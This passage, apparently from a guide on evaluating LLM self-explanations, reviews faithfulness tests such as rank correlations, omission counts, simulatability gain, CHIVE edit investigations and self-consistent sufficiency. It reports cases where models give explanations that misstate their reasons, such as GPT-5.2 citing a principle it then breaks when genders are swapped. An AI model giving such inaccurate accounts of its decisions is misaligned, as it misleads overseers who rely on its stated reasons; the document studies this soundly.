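To compare the stated order with the scores, Pawar and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For n factors without ties, where d is the difference between a factor's two ranks, the formula is:

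$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The harmful request ranks first by PN among the cited factors, the jailbreak second and the personal data third. These ranks differ from the stated ranks by 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

For a single decision, the correlation is close to useless as a test. Three factors have only six possible orders, and three of those give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so an explanation that ordered its factors at random would score at least 0.5 half the time.

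The explanation also omits the request for illegal advice, which scores 2/3, while the personal data scores 0. The correlation cannot detect this omission. If the explanation had put the harmful request first and the jailbreak second, the correlation would have been 1 even though the illegal advice was still missing.

Before acting on this, the operator sends the unchanged prompt 20 more times and gets a 4 on six of them. If the result changes 30% of the time without any edit, chance could easily explain the jailbreak's one change in three trials. Chance would also produce two or more changes about 22% of the time, so the evidence for the omission is weaker than it appeared from 2/3 against 0. The evidence for the harmful request is stronger, because the probability of three changes in three trials by chance is under 3%.

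If the operator counts a change only when the score falls below the review threshold of 4, the PN of the jailbreak and of the illegal advice drops to 0. The harmful request is then the only passage that matters for routing, so the explanation no longer omits a passage that matters, and the rank correlation becomes 0.

### What the tests found

Pawar and colleagues ran the procedure on 100 synthetic client profiles and 100 synthetic prompts. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages from eight categories. Their eight model settings cover five models, because GPT-5.4 appears at four levels of reasoning effort. The mean rank correlations between the stated order and the scores were:

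| Model setting | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Prompt, necessity | Prompt, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
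| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Random ordering would average 0. A mean of 0.349 is equivalent to ordering the factors perfectly for 35% of clients and randomly for the rest. Across 100 responses, random ordering would give a mean between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of cases, so most of these results are clearly better than chance. Haiku's necessity score for prompts is not clearly better than chance, and its necessity score for advisors is barely outside that range. The overall means count GPT-5.4 four times. Weighting the five models equally would lower the advisor sufficiency mean from 0.354 to about 0.30 and change the others only slightly.

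The correlations leave out some of the worst explanations. If all three cited factors have the same score, the correlation is undefined and Pawar and colleagues exclude the response, so an explanation that cited three factors with a PN of 0 would not lower the average.

The omission test can detect that explanation. In the advisor case, 57.6% of responses had an omission under necessity and 58.1% under sufficiency. In the prompt-risk case, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%. The uncited factors were often strong. The highest-scoring uncited client field had a mean PN of 0.698, close to the first-cited field's 0.731 and well above the other two cited fields' 0.583 and 0.482. Its mean PS of 0.492 was higher than that of any cited field.

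A model can order the factors it cites well but still leave out higher-scoring ones. For advisors, Sonnet 5 ordered its cited fields better than Opus 4.6 but left out a higher-scoring field more often, in 64% of responses against 51% under necessity and 76% against 52% under sufficiency. For prompts, Sonnet 5 was better than Haiku at both ordering and choosing factors, with necessity omissions in 14% of responses against Haiku's 31%.

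#### Reasoning effort

GPT-5.4 made fewer sufficiency omissions at higher reasoning effort. As effort rose from none to low, medium and high, the omission rate fell from 76% to 60%, 48% and 40% in the advisor case, and from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3% in the prompt-risk case. The correlations did not improve steadily, and all four were lower at high effort than at low.

The fall in omissions is large and consistent, but it might not mean that the explanations got better. With more reasoning, the model might become less likely to choose the original advisor when given only one field. More of the PS scores would then be 0, and an uncited factor with a score of 0 can't be an omission. The mean PS at each level of effort would help settle this, but Pawar and colleagues do not report it. A difference in temperature could also contribute, since GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature of 0 only with reasoning off.

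#### Which factors the models cite

Across the 18 client fields, how often models cited a field correlated strongly with its average PN (0.903) and PS (0.808). Financial goals, age and investible assets were prominent on every measure. The correlations were weaker across the eight risk categories (0.690 for PN and 0.500 for PS). Models frequently cited jailbreak attempts, although this category scored below two others on both PN and PS. Pawar and colleagues call this a salience gap and suggest that the explanations may emphasise categories that sound more critical.

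The specific finding about jailbreaks is more informative than the two correlations. With only eight categories, a random ranking would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.690 more than one time in 20. The format also forced some citations, because a model asked for three factors in a prompt with three risky passages would normally cite all three. The citation counts can reflect a preference only when the prompt has a fourth risky passage or the model cites a category that isn't in the prompt.

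Different models tended to cite the same factors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the factors two models cited was 0.676 for advisors and 0.729 for prompts. An operator shouldn't treat a second model's agreement as confirmation, because both models may share the same idea of what should matter when matching a client with an advisor.

#### Cited and uncited sets

Pawar and colleagues also compared whole sets of client fields. The three cited fields had a mean necessity score (PN) of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited fields. The mean sufficiency scores were 0.264 and 0.261, respectively. With sets of two, the cited fields scored higher on necessity (0.640 to 0.617) but lower on sufficiency (0.323 to 0.345).

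The comparison favours the three uncited fields, because the researchers picked them from 15 candidates after seeing the scores. If all 18 fields had a true PN of 0.5 and each were tested three times, the cited fields would average 0.5 and the best three uncited fields would average about 0.86 by luck alone. The cited fields scored about as high as these three uncited fields, which is evidence that the models' choice of fields was better than random.

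In a smaller pilot, GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked every available factor for 40 clients and 40 prompts. For clients, mean PN fell from 0.359 at rank 3 to 0.208 at rank 4, which suggests that the top three fields have more influence. But in 55.0% of responses, a field below rank 3 had a higher PN than at least one of the top three. For prompts, mean PN rose from 0.202 at rank 3 to 0.667 at rank 4, so the passage the model ranked last often mattered a lot. Pawar and colleagues treat the pilot as exploratory.

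### How many omissions chance would produce

Avoiding any omission is very hard when there are 18 factors. There are 816 possible sets of three, and if no two factors tie, only one is the true top three. Random choices would therefore produce an omission 99.9% of the time, so the models, with an omission rate of 57.6%, did far better than guessing.

Coarse scores also create spurious omissions. Suppose all 18 factors have a true PN of exactly 0.5, so that no choice of three can be wrong. With three independent trials per factor, some factors will score 1 and others 0 by chance, and the test will report an omission about 98% of the time. The observed rate is much lower, so the real factors do not all have a PN of 0.5, but some of the reported omissions may still be due to chance. Pawar and colleagues carefully describe the rates as counts of one observed score exceeding another.

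The same calculations for prompts show why the rates for the two use cases can't be compared directly:

| Assumption | 18 factors | 4 factors | 3 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties, and the explanation picks three at random | 99.9% | 75% | 0% |
| Every factor has a true PN of 0.5, with three independent trials | 98% | 58% | 0% |
| Each factor has an even chance of always or never changing the output, and the explanation picks three at random | 88% | 44% | 0% |

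An explanation that cites all three risky passages in a three-passage prompt cannot omit any. Pawar and colleagues do not say how many of the 100 prompts had only three passages. If half did, and the models cited only passages that were present, the 25.8% rate would mean omissions in about 52% of the four-passage prompts. That is close to the advisor figure, although there is far less to omit from four passages than from 18 fields.

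Ties also affect the omission rates, because an uncited factor must score strictly higher to count. The lowest rate in the study, 8.9% for prompts under sufficiency, is low largely because of ties at zero. The highest-scoring uncited passage had a mean PS of only 0.112. With three trials, any score above zero is at least 1/3, so no more than about 34% of those passages can have scored above zero. An omission was impossible in the other two-thirds of cases, and occurred at least a quarter of the time where it was possible. The equivalent figure for advisors under necessity is between 58% and 83%.

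Temperature affects the number of ties. If a component always gives the same answer to the same input, its three trials are identical, so the second and third add no information. Every score is then 0 or 1, which produces many ties. The bottom row of the table covers this case, and its chance rates are lower than those in the row above. A little randomness breaks the ties and can turn them into omissions.

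Judging by the study's own figures, some randomness remained. If answers were perfectly repeatable, every omission would involve an uncited factor with a score of 1, so the mean score of the highest uncited factor would be at least as high as the omission rate. For advisors under sufficiency, the mean was 0.492 and the omission rate was 58.1%. If both figures cover the same responses, the highest uncited score was between 0 and 1 in at least 13% of them, which means the component gave different answers to identical inputs. Those inputs were nearly blank profiles, though, and answers to complete profiles may vary less.

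After scoring all 18 fields, an operator can work out a chance rate for a particular decision without any further calls, using a short program to count how many of the 816 possible sets of three fields would have had an omission. If the actual explanation had no omission, it passed a demanding test if 90% of the sets would have had one, but almost any explanation would have passed if only 5% would have.

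When the test reports an omission, the operator can retest just the two factors involved, with ten new trials each. The uncited factor was singled out because it had the highest of 15 scores, so its original score is probably too high. If both factors have a PN of 0.5, the uncited one will score higher again only about 41% of the time. If the uncited factor changes the decision in nine of its new trials and the cited factor does so in only one, it is much more likely that the explanation should have cited the uncited factor.

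## Testing whether an explanation predicts other answers

Editing one field at a time shows whether the cited factors mattered to a recommendation, but an explanation usually also leads its reader to expect certain recommendations for other clients. Suppose the advisor component explains the 62-year-old student's match by writing that people who return to university need an advisor used to irregular incomes. A reader would then expect the same advisor for a 45-year-old with the same plans, and probably a different one for a 62-year-old who is selling a business. The operator can check both expectations by running the component on those two clients.

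Chen and colleagues tested LLM explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) by having an observer read a model's answer and explanation, then predict its answers to related questions. They scored how often the observer was right, as a measure of what they called counterfactual simulatability. But the observer may not need the explanation to predict correctly. If the component sends nearly every client to the same advisor, anyone who has seen one recommendation can guess the next.

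Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have the observer predict twice:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester picks a related input that differs from the original in some way.
3. An observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the related input, and predicts the model's new answer. The observer then makes a second prediction with the explanation in view.
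4. The model answers the related input, and the tester marks both predictions.

The simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Dividing this by the largest gain possible gives the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$NSG = \frac{A_{with} - A_{without}}{1 - A_{without}}$$

If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanations and 79% with them, accuracy rises by 9 percentage points out of a possible 30. The NSG is therefore 9/30, or 30%, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations made predictions less accurate.

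The division can make a tiny gain look large when the observer is already accurate. A rise in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.96 gives an NSG of 20%, the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60, so readers need both accuracies as well as the NSG.

The measure is also a poor way to score a single explanation. An operator could write 20 variants of the student's profile and find that an observer predicts 14 of the recommendations without the explanation and 16 with it. The NSG would be 33%, based on a difference of only two predictions. For one decision, the individual mistakes are more useful than the score. If the observer predicts a recommendation correctly without the explanation and wrongly with it, the operator has found a client for whom the explanation is misleading.

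### What explanations added for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers. Five smaller or cheaper LLMs served as observers.

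On average, the explanations helped observers predict every one of the 18 models. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Pairs on which all five observers were wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
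| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger models did not necessarily explain themselves better. NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but Gemma 3 4B had the highest value, and the commercial models showed no clear trend. Extra reasoning effort made a small difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2.

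NSG varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% for the diabetes questions but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an overall NSG of 33.7% but scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, where observers would have done better to ignore its explanations. An operator can't assume that a model with a good published average will explain itself well on the operator's own task.

Part of the gain came from observers making fewer false predictions of change. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. A text that persuaded observers to expect consistency could have produced some of that improvement even if it didn't describe the model's reasons.

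#### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate ranged from about 5% to 15% across models and was highest for the smallest ones. In one case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it will kill four men if it continues ahead or four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which broke its stated principle and again killed the men.

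Each model answered each question only once, so one pair of answers can't prove that gender determined the outcome. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The 5% to 15% figure probably overstates how often explanations do harm. The definition does not require that any observer was right beforehand, so the count includes pairs that all five would have missed anyway. It also includes pairs on which the model's answer varies by chance. To measure the effect of this variation, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. That observer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The real observers reached about 35% for both, so most of their errors had a cause other than chance variation.

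In the breast cancer questions, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the related patient differed in radiation therapy. They were no more common when the patient differed in the tumour's degree of malignancy, although that feature influenced the answers most. In the income questions, a difference in race, sex or age did not raise the rate overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 once changed its prediction when race and marital status changed, after giving an explanation that mentioned neither.

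### How the related inputs shape the result

A simulatability score depends on which related inputs the tester picks. Suppose an explanation cites only the client's financial goals. If the related clients differ from the original only in contact preference, the explanation implies that the model's answer will stay the same, which most observers would have guessed without it. The explanation can improve their predictions far more when the related clients have different goals.

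Mayne and colleagues chose their related inputs from real data. They sorted numbers such as age into ranges, then treated two records in a dataset as related if they differed in at most two features. They also balanced the related records to include a mix of correct answers, as given by the dataset.

They had three reasons for this approach. Single-factor edits cannot show whether an explanation captures how several factors combine. Artificial edits can also produce people who do not exist, such as an executive on an entry-level salary, or a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. And if the related input is too different, the observer needs knowledge that the explanation never covered. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict the model's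 answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer also needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight. In a follow-up experiment with Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell as the researchers allowed more features to differ.

A disadvantage of real records is that when two clients differ in both age and assets and receive different advisors, we can't tell which difference mattered. Editing one field at a time is better for finding that out.

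An operator may also struggle to find suitable records. The six ordinary datasets in the study have between 8 and 13 features, each with a handful of values. If a client's record has 18 fields, some of them free text, there may be no past record that differs from it in only two. The operator would then have to write the variants by hand or have an LLM write them. When Mayne and colleagues used an LLM to write related versions of questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below the main results. The questions differed as well as the method, so the method may not explain the lower scores.

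Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared ways of writing the related questions. They started with yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and produced seven sets of related questions. Three LLMs each wrote one set freely. The other four sets came from specific changes to the original questions: replacing a key term with a close alternative, swapping a word like "all" for "some", adding a background fact, or reversing an assumption. No set produced the largest gain in every condition. The specific changes generally gave more stable results than the freely written questions, but which change worked best depended on which LLM was the observer.

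### Human observers and LLM observers

Hong and Roth also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The change ranged from a 2-point fall to a 6-point rise across the seven sets of questions.

Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this rise may come from looking at the same question a second time, because the study had no group that looked twice without an explanation. Still, accuracy hardly rose, so a human reviewer who reads the component's reasons may approve its recommendation more readily without being any better at telling how the component behaves.

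The participants' written comments help explain the mixed results. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they had left out. Sometimes they distracted participants with a detail that sounded relevant. One participant read that mail carriers had a less dangerous job than some others, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

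LLM observers appeared to benefit far more than people did. The weaker of the two gained about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger about 15. These figures are not directly comparable with the human results, because the LLM observers first had to decide whether the model's answer could be inferred at all, and some of their gain may come from being more willing to guess. On the questions that people also answered, LLM and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. An operator who wants to know whether explanations help human reviewers should therefore test this with human reviewers.

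Stronger observers gained less in both studies. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two observers with the best unaided accuracy gained about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three, partly because they had fewer errors left to correct. But their NSG was also lower; it works out at about 23% or 24%, against 33% to 36% for the others. A more capable observer can work out more from the input and the answer alone, so future observers may gain less than the published figures.

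The LLM observers in the two studies also had opposite tendencies. In Mayne and colleagues' study, they predicted too many changes in the model's answers, while in Hong and Roth's, they tended to repeat the model's original answer. Explanations generally reduced both tendencies, which is some evidence that they do more than push every observer towards expecting the same answer again.

It remains unclear whether a chain of thought predicts other answers better than a short statement of reasons. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations worked better, perhaps because the chains of thought were over five times as long and made the relevant points hard to find. Hong and Roth found almost no difference in their first study. Their second study, reported in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), tested three models on questions about a passage of text.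 Chains of thought raised the observer's rate of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while short explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. In that task, a chain of thought often quotes the passage or notes what the passage leaves out, which may help the observer predict the answer to another question about it. A chain of thought from a decision component that judges unrelated cases would probably help less in this way.

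### CHIVE: investigating behaviour that nobody expected

The studies so far start with ordinary questions. An operator who is diagnosing a fault starts with an output that looks wrong. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system for cases like this, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
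2. **Screen.** A second LLM, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a given response shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An LLM agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to find out what drives the behaviour. After each edit, the model answers again 30 times, and another LLM applies the same yes-or-no question to every response.
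4. **Verify.** An LLM judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation began with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. To test whether the names "max" and "min" were causing the error, the agent renamed them "a" and "b". Errors fell from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30.

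Further edits made the explanation more precise. Renaming just one of the two parameters brought the error rate below 20%, so the model needed both names to make the mistake reliably. With the names "upper" and "lower", it was wrong 57% of the time. Adding a comment that explained what each number really did had little effect, and the model was still wrong 73% of the time. A developer who had stopped after the first edit might have expected such a comment to fix the problem.

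Each investigation also supplies claims for testing observers. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 points or less, and they discard the intermediate cases. With 30 responses before and after the edit, chance would almost never produce a 50-point change, so the labels are much more reliable than a score from three trials. But discarding the intermediate cases makes the test easier than real diagnosis, where an edit may well shift an error rate from 60% to 35%.

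A complete investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating LLM, excluding the cost of running the model under study. With 15 edits, the model under study would answer up to 480 times, over four times the 108 calls needed to test 18 client fields one at a time. However, the investigating LLM can follow up unexpected results and test influences that are not on any list.

In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses, and its chain of thought pointed to the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4.

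#### Whether these explanations helped an observer

CHIVE's explanations come from the investigating agent. Karvonen and colleagues also asked the two models they studied to explain their own behaviour, and gave those explanations to five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The observers judged claims about edits with and without the explanations. Ordinary self-explanations did not help them for either model. Tools that read a model's activations did not help either.

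The researchers then trained the two models on thousands of CHIVE's reports to explain unexpected behaviour by naming its causes and the edits that demonstrate them. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate than they would have been with the transcript alone. The models described specific edits with confidence and were often wrong. A team that evaluated the training only with a weak observer would have concluded that it worked.

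These results seem to conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues, but the tasks are very different. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that explanations may work better when a model classifies structured records than when it behaves oddly in open-ended conversations. If so, an operator should expect the component's reasons to be more useful in routine matching than after a strange mistake, which is when a developer is most likely to read them.

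### Do models know something about themselves that outsiders don't?

If a self-explanation helps an observer predict a model's other answers, it may contain information about the model's own decision process, or it may just give sensible reasons that any capable model could have supplied. Researchers use the term "privileged access" when a model has information about itself that an outside observer cannot get.

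Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 cited her pay, position, age and education. For a related employee with more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different answers, and all five observers predicted a model's answer correctly only when given that model's own explanation.

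The advantage of models' own explanations is consistent but small. Outside explanations produced an NSG of 28% to 33%, about nine-tenths of that from the models' own. With an unaided accuracy of around 71%, the models' own explanations led to roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions per thousand than outside ones. The gap was larger in the second study by Hong and Roth, where Llama 3's chains of thought raised the rate of exact predictions by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for other models. In both studies, most of the benefit came from information about the task that would have helped with any model.

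In a different test, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. They also did the reverse, with Llama as the subject. If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same training, but neither model did.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
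|---|---|---|
| What the outside model knew about the subject | Its answer to one question | 23,944 training examples of how edits affected its behaviour |
| What the models produced | An explanation for a separate observer | A direct yes-or-no prediction |
| Models | Up to three from each of five families, including leading commercial ones | Two small open models |
| Inputs | Mostly structured records | Unexpected behaviour in conversations |
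| Advantage for the model itself | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG | None found |

The most important difference, in the first row, is what the outside model knew about the subject. In the swap test, it knew nothing about how the subject behaved on other inputs, and its explanation gave the reasons for its own answer. The result therefore shows that a model's explanation contains some information specific to that model, but not that an outsider couldn't have learned the same thing by watching the model's behaviour. The training test gave the outsider that chance, so it is closer to the definition of privileged access.

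An advantage in the swap test does not require a model to inspect its own reasoning either. Mayne and colleagues point out that models may have learned facts about themselves during training. An even simpler possibility is that the explanation matches the behaviour because both come from the same association. For example, a model that associates short service with resignation will probably use length of service when it predicts who will leave, and will probably also mention it when asked for reasons.

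The negative result may not hold for larger models, since Karvonen and colleagues used two models with about 8 billion parameters each. They also suggest that both models may still have been learning the subject's general habits, and that an advantage could appear only with more data. Earlier studies of this type had conflicting results. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access when they planted hints in the prompts, but Li and colleagues found it in a similar setting with the same two models as CHIVE's test.

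The two results are compatible if a model's self-explanations contain a little information about that model that an outsider could also learn from enough examples of its behaviour. In that case, for an operator without those examples, the component's own explanation is a slightly better guide than another model's. But the operator should not treat it as inside knowledge, and a long log of the component's past decisions might be just as informative.

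### Asking the model which edit would change its answer

An operator can also skip the observer and ask the component to make the prediction itself. For the 62-year-old student, the operator might ask which single field would have to change, and to what value, for the component to recommend someone else. The operator then makes that edit and runs the component several times. If the recommendation never changes, the component's prediction was wrong.

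Models have not been very good at predicting which edits to an input will change their answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that models could usually write a new input that changed their answer, but edited much more than they needed to. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models tended to change too little, and their answers stayed the same. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that models given their own edited inputs often didn't give the answers the edits were meant to produce.

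The 2026 results are consistent with this. The prompt that led Kalyvas and colleagues' models to make smaller, more sensible-looking edits also made those edits less likely to change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues similarly trained models to write reports in which they propose edits that would demonstrate the causes they name, and many of those edits would not have worked.

The test has to limit the size of the edit. If the component proposes replacing the student's whole profile with that of a 30-year-old business owner, the recommended advisor will almost certainly change, but the developer will learn nothing about the original match. Limiting the component to one field from the fixed list prevents this and allows a comparison with guessing. If the operator's earlier tests showed that changing any one of 9 fields, out of 18, would alter the recommendation, a component that named a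 field at random would pass half the time. If only the occupation field had that effect, a random choice would pass one time in 18, so a correct answer would be much more impressive.

A successful edit doesn't rule out other explanations. Changing "student" to "retired teacher" may produce a different advisor, but so might changing her age or her goals, which would be consistent with the component's explanation. A failed edit is more informative because it contradicts a specific claim in that explanation. With ten runs of each profile and one call to request the edit, the whole test takes only 21 calls.

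## What inputs and outputs cannot show about a single explanation

Behavioural tests can refute an explanation or support it for the inputs tested. But they cannot confirm how the component reached its decision, because different processes can return the same answers.

An invented pool of three advisors shows the problem:

| Advisor | Usual client assets | Usual client age |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Under $250,000 | Under 40 |
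| Quinn | $250,000 to $1 million | 40 to 60 |
| Reyes | Over $1 million | Over 60 |

The component matches a client who has $2 million with Reyes and cites the client's investible assets. It may have compared those assets with the range that each advisor handles. Or it may have taken the client's wealth as a sign that she is old, ignored the age on her profile, and looked for the advisor with the oldest clients.

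Because wealth and age rise together in this pool, both processes return the same advisor for every possible client. Under either one, lowering her assets far enough changes the advisor, editing any other field has no effect, and keeping only her assets still returns Reyes. The operator could try every combination of client fields without learning which process is in use.

The operator could tell the two apart by swapping the age ranges of Patel and Reyes in the pool. A component that compares assets would still return Reyes, while one that guesses age would return Patel. The difference could matter in use. If the firm hired an advisor for wealthy people in their thirties, a component that guessed age from wealth might start sending that advisor the clients with the least money.

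Passing the swap test rules out only one rival explanation. A component that compares assets but uses guessed age to break ties would also pass. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish a component that checks the advisors' ranges in ascending order from one that checks them in descending order, because the two always give the same output. An operator has no reason to care about that difference, but it means that behaviour can't identify the process even in principle.

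Many tests of faithfulness rely on Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. The two ways of choosing Reyes violate this assumption. Refuting an explanation does not require it. If the explanation had cited the client's marital status, but changing that field, alone or together with other fields, never altered the recommendation, the claim of influence would be false however the component worked internally.

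Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated system for investigating odd behaviour. They define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. They expect many explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, even after a full investigation, and treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

### The inputs a test takes for granted

How far a result extends also depends on which inputs the tester considered. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) proved this for sufficiency in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*. They extended sufficiency from lists of factors to free text by asking whether other inputs that could have the same explanation get the same output. For both lists and free text, someone has to choose the input distribution, which specifies which other inputs are possible and how common each one is.

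Their theorem applies whenever inputs that share an explanation can get different outputs. The explanation can then be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another.

Suppose a component sends clients who are over 60 and have more than $1 million to Reyes, unless they own a business, in which case it sends them to Quinn. The explanation for one recommendation is "she is over 60 and has more than $1 million". At a firm whose wealthy older clients are all retired employees with no businesses, this explanation is enough to predict the recommendation. At a firm where half of these clients own businesses, the same explanation of the same component leaves Reyes and Quinn equally likely.

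Nguyen and colleagues propose letting the model supply the distribution. Their metric, SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), works as follows:

1. The model answers the original input.
2. In response to a separate prompt, the model writes an explanation.
3. A further prompt gives the model its explanation and asks for alternative inputs that fit it.
4. The model answers each alternative input under the original task prompt.
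5. The tester compares the distribution of these answers with the distribution of answers to the original input.

If the advisor component explained the 62-year-old student's match by her return to university, it would have to invent other clients to whom that explanation could apply. The explanation would score well if the component matched those clients with the same advisor. Unlike a test of listed factors, this test does not require anyone to guess in advance what the component might rely on.

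The setting favours the model, because it writes the inputs it is tested on. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient. The scores correlated only weakly with the model's size, its accuracy and how uncertain its outputs were, so switching to a larger model is unlikely to fix the problem. SCSuff agreed with more targeted tests where both applied. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal values at the last token, which might eventually help flag poor explanations.

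A good SCSuff score is harder to interpret than a bad one. A component that wrote ten near-copies of the student would probably give them all the same advisor, and the explanation would score well however little it contained. LLM-written inputs can also misrepresent how the data works. *LIBERTy* (2026) compared LLM-written counterfactuals with ones derived from a known causal model of the data, and found that the LLM's edits followed rough assumptions instead of the actual mechanism. An operator with enough client records could skip the third step and pick real clients who fit the explanation, so that the result would apply to the firm's clients instead of the component's idea of them.

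#### A profile full of unknowns

The sufficiency score (PS) used by Pawar and colleagues also assumes a strange input distribution. Each field is tested with the other 17 client fields set to "UNKNOWN", so sufficiency is relative to a single profile, of a kind the component may never see in service. The component might treat that profile as coming from someone who refused to fill in the form, and choose the advisor who handles new enquiries. If that was not the advisor it originally chose, every field would have a PS of 0, however the component had used the full profile.

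Hase, Xie and Bansal raised this problem for explanation tests in general. Inputs with features removed are unlike the ones the model learned from (out of distribution), so the model's response to them may not reflect how it handles ordinary inputs. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes such inputs as "broken" and links them to unstable explanations and misleading attributions. To address this, it uses an LLM to fill each gap with fluent text.

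According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, LLMs may respond to damaged inputs by refusing to answer or by carrying on as if nothing were missing. Models have continued to predict the sentiment of a text after researchers removed every word that expressed any, presumably by relying on prior knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can count against an explanation that attributed the prediction to the missing words, but it also shows that a model can fill in information that has been removed from its input.

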